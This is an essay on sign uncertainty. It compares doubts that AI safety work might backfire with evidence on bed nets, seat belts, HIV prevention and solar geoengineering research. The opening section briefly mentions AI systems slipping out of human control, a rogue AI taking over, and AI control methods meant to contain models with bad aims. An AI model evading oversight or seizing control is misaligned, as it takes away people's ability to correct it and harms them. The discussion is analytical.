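# Sign uncertainty in global health, animal welfare and climate interventions

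## The worry about AI safety work and the reply that every cause shares it

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an intervention does more good than harm, counting everything it changes compared with what would have happened without it. Donors and governments rarely see this net effect. They see the intended result, such as malaria cases averted or tonnes of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, and have to estimate or ignore the rest. Critics of AI safety work emphasize this uncertainty because efforts to make AI less dangerous might make it more dangerous. A common reply is that bed nets, farm animal reforms and climate policy face it too. The strength of that reply depends a lot on how those other interventions have turned out.

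AI safety work is research and policy that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, groups the harms into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (false output, or systems that slip out of human control) and systemic risks such as job losses. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities before release, build safeguards that block harmful requests, and draft company policies and laws. Much of the technical work is on alignment, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines roughly as getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. The field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, though a commenter thought the count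 missed dozens of organisations.

Some people who work on AI safety think their own work could do net harm, and *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) collects many of the reasons. An AI that reliably does what its operators want will also do so for operators who want to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, though they think alignment methods without that side effect are possible in principle. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes how safety research could also lead to the release of a dangerous model. Suppose a developer will release a model at a 10% risk of catastrophe, when the public would do better to insist on 1%. Research that cuts the risk from 12% to 9% makes the model safer but also gets it released. Wei Dai makes a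 related argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*. If leaders hold a model back only while they can see an unsolved problem, solving the visible problems brings release forward while the hidden ones remain, so such work has "low or even negative expected value". Several commenters doubted that leaders hold anything back. If they are right, the concern about earlier release mostly goes away.

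The reply is a parity argument. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, gives the short version in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*: judge bed nets by their effects on all future generations and the odds of doing good come out close to 50/50 there too. In premises, with the conclusion last, it runs:

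1. Bed nets, farm animal reforms and climate policies also have indirect effects that could outweigh their benefits.
2. We do not reject those causes for it.
3. So sign uncertainty alone is no reason to reject AI safety work.

Premise 1 is about flow-through effects, meaning indirect effects beyond the intended outcome or beneficiaries. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why You Should Care About Indirect Effects* gives a beneficial example, in which nets reduce malaria, so people lose less work to illness and the economy grows. It notes that such effects might surpass the direct one. In *Flow-through effects* (2013), GiveWell staff wrote that they expected economic development to be substantially net positive, but had done less empirical research on this than they would like. Dickens (2015) was less sure in *Are GiveWell Top Charities Too Speculative?*, and thought the same charities might be much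 better than they look or might do harm. The effects Dickens lists for bed nets include a larger population because fewer people die, a smaller one because birth rates fall earlier, and more meat eating as people get richer.

A list of possible effects proves little, since anyone can write one for any intervention. Premise 1 needs measurements from trials, price data, emissions records and surveys that show how large a feared effect is, or that it doesn't occur. When nobody can measure the effect, as with most consequences a century from now, the evidence comes from a model, and premise 1 is only as strong as that model and its assumptions.

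Premise 2 is a claim about what people do, and it implies that they are right to do it. Nine years after Dickens raised the problem, GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant for more nets (GiveWell, *Against Malaria Foundation*). Alignment researchers treat their own field in much the same way. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that the methods which teach a model to refuse bomb-making questions can also teach it to refuse political ones, but they say they are not arguing for halting the research. None of this shows that carrying on is justified. Interventions that went wrong are better evidence. If governments and charities dropped or changed them once someone had measured the harm, then people do reject causes over their sign when they know it, and premise 2 covers only the cases where nobody knows yet.

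Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if AI safety work resembles the other causes in how soon harm shows up, whether anyone can trace it to the intervention, and whether anyone can undo it. Evidence on detection and correction is relevant to this step but to neither premise. The conclusion includes the word "alone" because sign uncertainty might be a reason when there is no prospect of finding out the sign, even if it is not a reason by itself.

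The parity argument can also run in reverse. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, examines an AI safety intervention and concludes that someone who weighs all consequences impartially has no grounds in that case for preferring one strategy to another, and expects the same problem with other interventions. A reader who agrees will keep premise 1 and give up premise 2. For that reader, the parity argument puts bed nets in the same position as AI safety work without supporting AI safety work. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, allows that other norms, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide action.

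### Three things people call sign uncertainty

The parity argument also fails if "sign uncertainty" changes its meaning halfway through, which is easy to let happen.

Sometimes the phrase refers only to a chance of a bad outcome. Suppose a health programme has an 80% chance of averting 100 deaths and a 20% chance of causing 50. Its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 deaths averted, so the programme is worth running even though it might turn out badly. Almost every action carries this sort of risk, so premise 1 is true in this sense but harmless.

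Schmied tentatively guesses that AI safety work has maybe a 60% chance of having been net positive so far. That probability doesn't determine the expected value, which also depends on how good the good outcomes are and how bad the bad ones are. For example, a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 200 give an expected value of −20. Odds of 51/49 could likewise go with a very good or very bad expected value.

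The problem is harder when the sign of the expected value is itself unclear. DiGiovanni's example is AI control, meaning methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad. Such work might reduce the chance that a rogue AI takes over and then colonises space, but it might also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. DiGiovanni therefore assumes that the effect on that chance could be anything from a 2-percentage-point decrease to a 1-point increase. If we count a takeover as a loss of 100 and ignore everything else, the expected value ranges from +2 to −1.

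DiGiovanni made those numbers up and says so, but claims that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges and that picking the midpoint would be arbitrary. Imprecise credences represent beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Under DiGiovanni's rule, an action beats inaction only if it comes out ahead under every function in the set, and the action here does not. Complex cluelessness is a closely related idea, in which someone has real reasons on both sides about an act's long-run effects but no principled way to weigh them. Someone who insists on one best guess will always get a sign from the calculation, but the next consideration may flip it.

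The estimate can be wrong about either of two conditions, which DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness and implementation robustness. Outcome robustness means that the intended change would be good. Implementation robustness means that the intervention moves things in that direction without changing something else that matters more. The doubts about bed nets are largely about implementation. Hardly anyone questions whether reducing child deaths from malaria is a good aim, but people worry about what else the nets change.

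The sign of an intervention's effect can also depend on the donor's values, even when the facts are the same. If bed nets raise incomes and families spend some of the money on chicken, a donor who counts only people sees two gains, while a donor who gives enough weight to the chickens sees a loss that could exceed both. The two donors may agree exactly on the number of chickens, so more data won't resolve their disagreement.

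Serious critics of AI safety work usually mean that its expected value is unclear. To reply that other causes share this problem, a defender has to show that the expected value of bed nets, cage-free laws or carbon prices is unclear in the same way. A bed-net programme might go badly, but that possibility alone doesn't make its expected value unclear.

### The offset ratio

Comparing a malaria programme with a fuel standard takes a measure that doesn't depend on the size of either. The offset ratio, r, is the loss an intervention induces divided by its direct gain:

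r = induced loss ÷ direct gain

net effect = direct gain × (1 − r)

An intervention backfires when r is above 1, because the induced loss then exceeds the direct gain. With a direct gain of 100:

| Induced loss | r | Net effect | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 70 | Offset |
| 130 | 1.3 | −30 | Backfire |
| −20 (an added gain of 20) | −0.2 | 120 | Amplification |

Different side effects of the same intervention add up, so a programme with both the loss of 30 and the added gain of 20 has an r of 0.1. The ratio gives the sign of the net effect but not its size. For example, a direct gain of 2 with an induced loss of 3 has an r of 1.5, which is a backfire, but the net loss is only 1.

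A policy that loses most of its benefit to an offset still does some good, so it has not backfired. At r = 0.9, a tenth of the gain survives. Each unit of net gain costs 1 ÷ (1 − r) times the direct figure, which is about 1.4 times at r = 0.3 and ten times at r = 0.9. That can be an excellent reason to spend the money on something else, but it is no reason to think the world would be better if nobody had spent it.

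In *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), GiveWell cuts the estimated value of a bed net programme in Uganda by 32%, because other funders might have paid for the nets if GiveWell's donors had not. If we treat that cut as an offset, r is about 0.3. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for the cut is 14% to 58%, so r is well below 1 even at the pessimistic end of that range. The same model adds 38% for further benefits, net of downsides, and subtracts 4% for concerns about the grantee. Multiplied together, the three adjustments leave about 90% of the original value, or an r of roughly 0.1.

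That figure covers only what is in the model. One participant in the forum discussion *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* objects that properly including indirect and long-run effects could change the sign of GiveWell's final number. This is the gap between the measured r and the true r, and measuring the modelled effects more carefully doesn't close it.

When r is uncertain, the sign of the expected net effect depends on the average r, not on how likely r is to exceed 1. Suppose the direct gain is 100 for certain, and r is 0.1 with 90% probability and 12 with 10% probability. The intervention has a 90% chance of doing good, but the average r is 1.29, so the expected net effect is −29. The sign of the expected value is unclear when several averages are defensible, some below 1 and some above, and the evidence is not enough to choose between them.

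This arithmetic requires gains and losses to share a unit. In climate policy they often do, since both can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. In other fields, someone has to choose how to convert one outcome into another. GiveWell sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1, and on that scale averting a malaria death is worth 116 if the child is under five and 73 if the person is older. If a programme averts ten deaths of children under five and harms 200 other people by one unit each, the gain is 1,160 and the loss is 200, so r is 0.17. A donor who valued averting a child's death at 15 would get a gain of 150 against the same loss, so r would be 1.33 and the donor would call the programme a backfire. The programme breaks even when averting a child's death is valued at 20.

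GiveWell calls its exchange rates "moral weights". When the loss falls on animals, the calculation needs a moral weight in a narrower sense, which is how much a being's welfare counts relative to a human's. An r for bed nets that includes the loss to chickens can be no more certain than the weight somebody chose for a chicken.

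## Whether safety measures make people take more risks

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. A driver wearing a seat belt might go faster, and someone who takes a drug to prevent HIV might stop using condoms. Researchers have tested for it since the 1970s, sometimes in randomised trials, so the evidence is better than for most ways an intervention could backfire. Climate researchers worry about a similar effect called mitigation deterrence, in which another response to warming weakens efforts to cut emissions.

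*Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more strictly, as a response that cancels the whole benefit. This definition comes from risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. The theory predicts an offset ratio of exactly 1. The looser definition is more useful here because it leaves the size of the response open.

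Moral hazard is a related idea from insurance. An insured driver may take less care because the insurer pays for the damage. A seat belt differs from insurance in that it makes a crash less deadly instead of shifting the cost to someone else, and the driver still bears the rest of the risk.

Selection is easy to mistake for risk compensation. If riskier people are more likely to adopt a safety measure, its users will have more accidents or infections than other people even if nobody changes their behaviour. For example, one early analysis reported that gay men on pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that prevents HIV, were 25 times more likely to catch gonorrhoea than gay men not taking it. But aidsmap's *Meta-analysis finds high but variable STI rates in PrEP studies* points out that PrEP studies had recruited men with high-risk sexual behaviour.

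Safety measures can also shift risk to third parties. If wearing seat belts makes drivers less careful, pedestrians face more danger, and the belts don't protect them.

### How much riskier people would have to become

Suppose a measure cuts the risk per exposure by a fraction e, and people respond by multiplying their exposure by k. If their total risk was 1 before, it is now

total risk = (1 − e) × k

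The measure backfires when k exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − e). With e = 0.6, each exposure carries 0.4 of the old risk, so people would need 2.5 times as many exposures to face the same total risk as before.

The direct gain is e and the induced loss is (1 − e)(k − 1), which gives

r = (1 − e)(k − 1) ÷ e

If people protected at e = 0.6 increase their exposure by 20%, r is 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.13.

| Protection per exposure (e) | Exposure needed to cancel it (k) |
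|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

It therefore takes a large increase in risk-taking to cancel out strong protection, and the main concern is measures that feel much safer than they are. The formula covers only the protected person. For third parties e is 0, so any increase in k leaves them worse off.

### Seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes, padded instrument panels and windshields that resist penetration. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that these rules had not reduced deaths. He fitted equations to published death rates, using economic and other variables, and compared their predictions with what happened under the rules. He concluded that more deaths outside the car had offset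 the lives saved inside it. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that this happened because the rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who then took more risks. His result puts r at about 1, which is a complete offset but not a backfire.

Other researchers soon criticized the method. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them unstable, so their predictions were of little use. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that the death rates combined things that should be separate. After Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped some misleading variables, it showed that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and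 found little or no offsetting behavior. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger.

State seat belt laws later allowed a better test, because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 states and Washington, D.C. from 1983 to 1997. In a simple comparison, places with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. This could mean that belts lead people to drive less carefully, as Peltzman argued, or that people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. To separate the two explanations, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use that came from new laws, whose timing depended mostly on politics.

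By that method, going from no belt use to full belt use cut the occupant death rate by 0.0052, about a quarter of its average. The death rate for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists rose by 0.0007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cohen and Einav also found no significant effect on pedestrian deaths alone, or on the number of accidents in the 17 states with data.

One result did support Peltzman. In one version of the model, laws that let police stop a car just for an unbelted driver were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars, and Cohen and Einav could not explain why. The same laws cut occupant deaths by about 6%. In a typical year, around 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died. If the increase in deaths outside cars is a real effect, the laws would save roughly 2,070 lives a year and cause 440 deaths, so r is about 0.2.

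In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. The stricter laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and the main models again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. However, when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four models after states moved from a weaker law to a stricter one, so some risk compensation among drivers is still possible.

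### HIV prevention

Male circumcision protects men about as well as the measure in the worked example. Three randomised trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda in the 2000s found that it cut men's HIV infections by roughly 50 to 60%. The men knew whether they were circumcised, so these figures already include the effect of any resulting change in their behaviour. In the South African trial, circumcised men reported somewhat more sexual contacts than the control group, but far fewer than 2.5 times as many.

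Most early PrEP trials hid from participants whether they had the drug or a placebo. This works well for measuring how much the drug protects people (e), but not for measuring how much feeling protected changes their behaviour (k). Both groups are equally unsure whether they have protection, so any change in behaviour is about the same in both and cancels out when they are compared. *A Decade of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* notes that several of these trials found no self-reported increase in risk-taking, but that is weak evidence about people who know they are protected.

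In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men, at 13 English clinics, to start PrEP immediately or a year later. The trial was open, so everyone knew which group they were in.

**Condom use and partners.** After a year, 21% of the men on immediate PrEP reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those still waiting. The total number of partners did not differ significantly. Other studies of men who have sex with men also tend to find less condom use, including most of those reviewed in *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018). *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) linked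 PrEP to condomless sex with 2.5 more partners per six months in a Los Angeles cohort of young Black and Hispanic men.

The pattern is different among heterosexual couples and sex workers. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* followed Kenyan and Ugandan couples in which one partner had HIV, and the share having condomless sex fell from 65% to 32% in the month after the other partner started PrEP. Sex workers have a financial reason to use condoms less when on PrEP, since clients pay more for sex without one. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. Condom use did not fall, and the share of women who used condoms with all of their last three clients rose by 11 percentage points. The evidence is weak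 because only 308 women remained in the analysis and they reported their own condom use.

*Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* (Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues, 2026) followed 650 Kenyan women at family planning clinics. Condomless sex was equally common among women who started PrEP and women who declined it, but about 94% had not used a condom the last time they had sex before the study, so there was hardly any room for an increase. The women who started PrEP later reported more new partners than those who declined it. However, they had also reported more new partners at enrolment (12% against 7%), and the analysis of partners did not adjust for this, so the later difference could easily be due to selection.

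**Other sexually transmitted infections (STIs).** In PROUD, 57% of men on immediate PrEP had at least one bacterial STI diagnosed during follow-up, against 50% of the other men. The men on PrEP had more tests, and the difference was not significant after McCormack and colleagues adjusted for this. For rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia, the infections one would most expect from sex without condoms, the adjusted odds were the same in both groups, though the confidence interval ran from 28% lower to 38% higher for men on PrEP.

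Larger datasets do show an increase in STIs after men start PrEP. A 2024 meta-analysis of 23 studies and 11,776 men, summarised in EATG's *Meta-analysis finds rise in overall STI incidence following PrEP initiation*, found a pooled effect of 1.15 for all STIs, 1.31 for chlamydia and 0.99 for syphilis, where 1 means no change. All but one of the studies were observational, and testing frequency varied between them.

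Such before-and-after figures are hard to interpret. In a Danish study of 1,326 PrEP users by von Schreeb and colleagues, STI diagnoses rose from 35.3 to 81.2 per 100 person-years after people started PrEP, but the number of tests tripled. Adjusting for testing and age reduced the increase to 35%. Weekly data showed that infections had started rising 10 to 20 weeks before people took PrEP. Von Schreeb and colleagues conclude that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks.

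That explains the early rise, but it doesn't show that PrEP had no effect afterwards. A recent STI was one way to qualify for the drug, which raised the rate just before people started. When the researchers left out the six months before people started PrEP, the adjusted increase was 91%. This figure is probably too high, because it ignores real infections before PrEP, and the 35% may be too low. Researchers in the Los Angeles cohort avoided part of the problem by testing men every six months, whether or not they were on PrEP. They found no increase in gonorrhoea or chlamydia, despite the extra partners. Among the Kenyan women, 19% of each group had an STI during the year.

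PROUD recorded 3 new HIV infections among men on immediate PrEP (1.2 per 100 person-years) and 20 among those waiting for it (9.0 per 100 person-years). This 86% reduction includes the effect of any change in behaviour. Mukasa and colleagues recorded only four infections, none of them in women who took PrEP consistently, which is too few to conclude much from.

### Vaccination

Some parents worried that vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, would encourage them to have sex. Jena, Goldman and Seabury (2015) compared US insurance records for about 21,600 vaccinated and 186,500 unvaccinated girls. The vaccinated girls had more sexually transmitted infections (STIs) after the vaccine, but they had also had more before it, and the gap barely widened. To avoid such pre-existing differences, Smith and colleagues (2015) compared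 girls in Ontario who were eligible for a new free school vaccination programme with girls born slightly too early for it. Among about 260,000 girls, the vaccine did not increase the risk of pregnancy or STIs (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.14).

Wright and colleagues (2022) used a monthly survey of British adults from October 2020 to March 2021. They matched people vaccinated against COVID-19 in January or February with similar people who were still waiting. Both groups said they followed the rules more closely as the winter went on, and there was no clear sign that vaccinated people relaxed. But the restrictions applied to everyone at the time, so the study can't show what people do when they are free to choose.

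### The size of the offset

An open trial sets an upper limit on r even if e is unknown. If n is the measured net reduction in risk, then n = e × (1 − r). Since e cannot be more than 1, r cannot be more than 1 − n. For HIV infections in PROUD, r is therefore at most 0.14, or 0.36 using the lower end of the trial's confidence interval for n. For circumcision, the limit is about 0.4 to 0.5.

Seat belts need a different calculation because riskier driving also endangers pedestrians. Laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40 to 50% of front-seat deaths in a given accident, but Cohen and Einav's estimate is only about 25%. If riskier driving explained the whole gap and e were 0.45, driving would have to be about 37% more dangerous, and deaths among people outside cars would rise by the same proportion. Using the yearly totals of 35,000 and 5,000 deaths, r would then be about 0.6. The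 true figure is probably lower, since careful drivers tend to buckle up first and have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them.

PrEP comes closest to backfiring when other STIs count as a loss. The most pessimistic Danish figure, a 91% increase, means about 32 extra STIs per 100 person-years. In a group with PROUD's HIV rate, PrEP prevents about 8 HIV infections over the same number of person-years, so there are four extra STIs for each HIV infection prevented. McCormack and colleagues cite a rate of only 1.34 per 100 person-years for men who have sex with men at English sexual health clinics generally, and at that rate there would be about 28 extra STIs for each HIV infection prevented. Even then, r would exceed 1 only if someone considered a usually curable infection more than 1/28 as bad as HIV, which requires lifelong treatment. Offering PrEP to people at high risk keeps r well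 below 1.

The vaccine studies found no clear change in behaviour, so the best estimate of r there is close to 0. Among the Kenyan and Ugandan couples, r may have been negative. A few seat belt studies, however, reported results that would amount to a backfire. Cohen and Einav cite McCarthy (1999), who found more fatal accidents after a belt law, and papers by Garbacz and by Risa, some of which linked more belt use to more deaths both inside and outside cars. McCarthy's result depends on a single change in the law, and the link in the other papers disappeared once Cohen and Einav accounted for people buckling up more where driving is dangerous.

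Risk compensation is therefore poor evidence for the parity argument's first premise. It happens, at least among some men on PrEP, but in the trials and the stronger seat belt studies it offset too little of the benefit to make the sign of the overall effect unclear.

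## Whether solar geoengineering research weakens emissions cuts

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray sulfur dioxide or other reflective particles into the stratosphere, imitating the cooling that follows a large volcanic eruption. Sulfur pollution from ships and power stations already cools the planet by accident. Spraying would be cheap compared with replacing fossil fuels and would work faster. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would go on acidifying, and scientists are unsure how the particles would affect the ozone layer and local weather.

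Researchers mostly describe solar geoengineering as an addition to emissions cuts. Critics worry that people will treat it as a replacement, so that even studying it weakens efforts to cut emissions, an effect called mitigation deterrence. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) quotes the climate scientist Jessica Wan, who calls the subject a longstanding taboo and says people have typically seen it as a way to deter mitigation.

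The usual name for this worry is "moral hazard", which covers at least three different claims:

- Members of the public will care less about emissions once they hear of a technical alternative.
- Governments will set weaker targets or put off expensive policies.
- Fossil fuel interests will use the idea to argue against cuts, whether or not they believe in it.

One can be true without the others. For example, a lobby can win a delay while most voters want faster cuts.

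The insurance term "moral hazard" also fits badly, because a public that relies on geoengineering still has to live with whatever warming and side effects follow. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner calls the term a misnomer and prefers "crowding out". He thinks crowding out is clearly real and that vested interests will exploit it, but he doesn't consider this a reason to stop the research.

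The argument that research backfires has four steps:

1. Research makes solar geoengineering look like a real option.
2. Support for emissions cuts then falls.
3. Governments weaken their emissions policies as a result.
4. The lost cuts do more harm than the research does good.

Lobbying could skip step 2, since a company that wants a delay doesn't need the public to change its mind.

### Research can also make the option look worse

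Few people have heard of solar geoengineering, so describing it to them changes what they believe about it. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave some Americans a short text about it. About 70% of those readers then said that some experts consider releasing sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere promising, compared with about 20% of people who had not read the text.

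But research can also produce discouraging results. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, give the example of ocean iron fertilisation, a 1988 proposal to feed algae with iron so that they take up carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the deep ocean. As with solar geoengineering, critics warned that field tests would lead to deployment. After more than a dozen experiments cast doubt on how well the method works and raised concerns about side effects, policymakers and funders turned to other ideas. Bodansky and Parker suggest that without those tests, governments might have tried it on a large scale in a crisis.

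Research on stratospheric particles may correct false hopes less well than research on iron did. *Solar Climate Intervention* (2021), a pair of published responses to Bodansky and Parker, includes one from a Lancaster University researcher who points out that small experiments can show how chemicals react in the stratosphere, but only a global intervention could show how the whole climate responds. The researcher also says that most modelling studies assume away technical and political limits, which makes the option look more workable than it is. Step 1 is therefore plausible for solar geoengineering, even though it failed for iron.

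### What happens to public support

Researchers have mostly tested step 2, by telling people about solar geoengineering and measuring how they feel about emissions cuts afterwards.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran one of the more careful experiments, with 2,284 Americans, and reported it in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*. Each participant read three texts. Two, on abortion and gene editing, were included to hide the study's purpose, and the third was about solar geoengineering, ordinary emissions cuts or racism, depending on the group. Participants could then donate up to £0.30 of their earnings to a charity, click on a petition, and state their views on a carbon tax and their plans to reduce their own emissions.

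| Outcome | Solar geoengineering text | Emissions cuts text | Racism text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

None of the differences between the solar geoengineering and racism groups was significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect their data could rule out, and excluded changes of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of people giving to the climate charity and more than 0.21 points in support for a carbon tax. This is good evidence against a dramatic effect. However, only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so a 5-point change would equal a third of its donors.

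The largest gap in the table is between people who read about ordinary emissions cuts and people who read about solar geoengineering. Intention to cut one's own emissions was 0.2 points higher in the first group. The main tests used the racism group as the baseline, so they did not directly compare these two groups. The gap matters if geoengineering takes up attention that emissions cuts would otherwise have received.

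Merk and Wagner (2023) made that comparison on a much larger scale in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, a set of Facebook experiments that showed advertisements for a large US environmental group to about 340,000 users. In the first experiment, which reached about 172,000 people, they measured how many "liked" the group's page. Advertisements that presented solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy did about as well as similar ones about clean technology. The exception was an advertisement that called solar geoengineering an excuse by Big Oil, which won more likes from conservatives and fewer from liberals than one that attacked Big Oil without mentioning geoengineering.

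Merk and Wagner aimed the other two experiments at people interested in the environment. One advertisement was only about cutting emissions. Another presented solar geoengineering as a distraction from cutting emissions, and a third presented it as a way to limit climate change without cutting emissions. They measured newsletter sign-ups in one experiment and likes in the other.

| Response and audience | Emissions cuts only | Solar as a distraction | Solar as a substitute |
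|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, liberals | 2.06% | 0.89% | 1.25% |
| Newsletter, moderates | 1.34% | 0.86% | 0.90% |
| Newsletter, conservatives | 0.75% | 0.51% | 0.65% |
| Likes, liberals | 2.70% | 3.07% | 2.74% |
| Likes, moderates | 2.55% | 3.56% | 2.40% |
| Likes, conservatives | 3.32% | 2.86% | 2.80% |

Merk and Wagner conclude that there is little consistent effect in either direction. That is fair for the experiments as a whole, but it plays down the newsletter result, in which mentioning solar geoengineering cut sign-ups among liberals by 39 to 57%. The advertisement with the larger drop told people not to let geoengineering distract them and asked for help in reducing emissions, so dislike of geoengineering can't easily explain the result. Advertisements about removing carbon dioxide from the air also reduced liberals' sign-ups, to 1.32% and 1.17%. Perhaps longer and more complicated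 messages attract fewer people, but the same messages did not reduce likes in general, and one increased likes among moderates. Newsletter sign-ups are also weak evidence of how people will vote or whether they will change their energy use.

Antoan and colleagues measured policy support more directly. They divided 2,509 US residents into groups that read about solar geoengineering, decarbonisation, both, or neither, then asked their views on eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. The solar geoengineering text described risks as well as benefits. Support was slightly higher in every group that read something, but no difference was significant. People who had read about solar geoengineering were less likely to think that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts (by 0.14 standard deviations). They were also more likely to think that failing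 to cut emissions now would force people to use risky technologies later (by 0.20 standard deviations).

*Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) did find that reading some descriptions of geoengineering reduced support for mitigation among both conservatives and other Americans. According to Antoan and colleagues, support fell after a very optimistic text, which suggested that people wouldn't have to do much more to reduce climate change, but not after a more moderate one. Merk and Wagner also cite a 2019 survey in which laypeople, but not experts, showed moral hazard.

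Like the optimistic text, much political communication is unbalanced. A company selling geoengineering or a politician who dislikes carbon taxes has no reason to use the balanced version. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), an experiment with 2,000 American voters, found that support for solar geoengineering depended much more on whether the message came from the voter's own party than on how it described the technology. Experiments with neutral texts may therefore not show what would happen if a party adopted geoengineering as its climate policy.

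### Games in which people can use geoengineering

*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how people behave when they can rely on someone else to act, which reading a text doesn't show. In it, 120 students played a game in groups of three for real money. In each round, a player had 100 units and could invest some of them in mitigation, which reduced everyone's losses from a coming disaster. Some players could then also use free geoengineering to reduce the losses. The highest level anyone in the group chose applied to the whole group, and too much was harmful.

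In the first five rounds, when nobody had the geoengineering option, average investment in mitigation was about 48 units in both conditions. Over the next ten rounds, it fell less with the option (to an average of 41.0 units) than without it (32.6). Cherry and colleagues suggest that players invested more in mitigation to protect themselves from whoever wanted the most geoengineering. That fear was reasonable, since groups ended up with about 25% more geoengineering than the best level.

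The side effects of geoengineering are uncertain, so Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, ran another game in which geoengineering could fail and wipe out everyone's money. Mitigation rose except when the risk of failure was very low, whereas standard theory predicted that the option to use geoengineering would reduce mitigation or leave it unchanged.

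That exception matters for research policy. If people cut emissions partly out of fear of geoengineering, research showing that it is safe removes some of their incentive. The games also leave out fossil fuel companies, elections and the decades over which real governments can delay. They are decent evidence that people don't automatically reduce their efforts when they have a backup, but weak evidence about how the United States or China would behave.

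### From public opinion to policy

Antoan and colleagues concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, as long as the public gets realistic messages. In an online discussion of their paper in October 2025, Olaf Corry, a scholar of the politics of climate intervention, called this a huge leap. Public opinion doesn't determine climate policy, and Corry expects elites to have even more control over solar geoengineering. Most Americans already favour faster emissions cuts, but this support has not produced them. Research could still weaken emissions cuts through politics, markets or ideology without changing survey answers.

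Douglas MacMartin, who researches solar geoengineering, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to government policy. But he doubted that people would treat geoengineering as permission to keep emitting, "any more than people run red lights because they have airbags". The evidence on seat belts supports his point about drivers. However, drivers who run red lights risk their own lives, while a government that delays emissions cuts leaves most of the damage to other countries and later generations.

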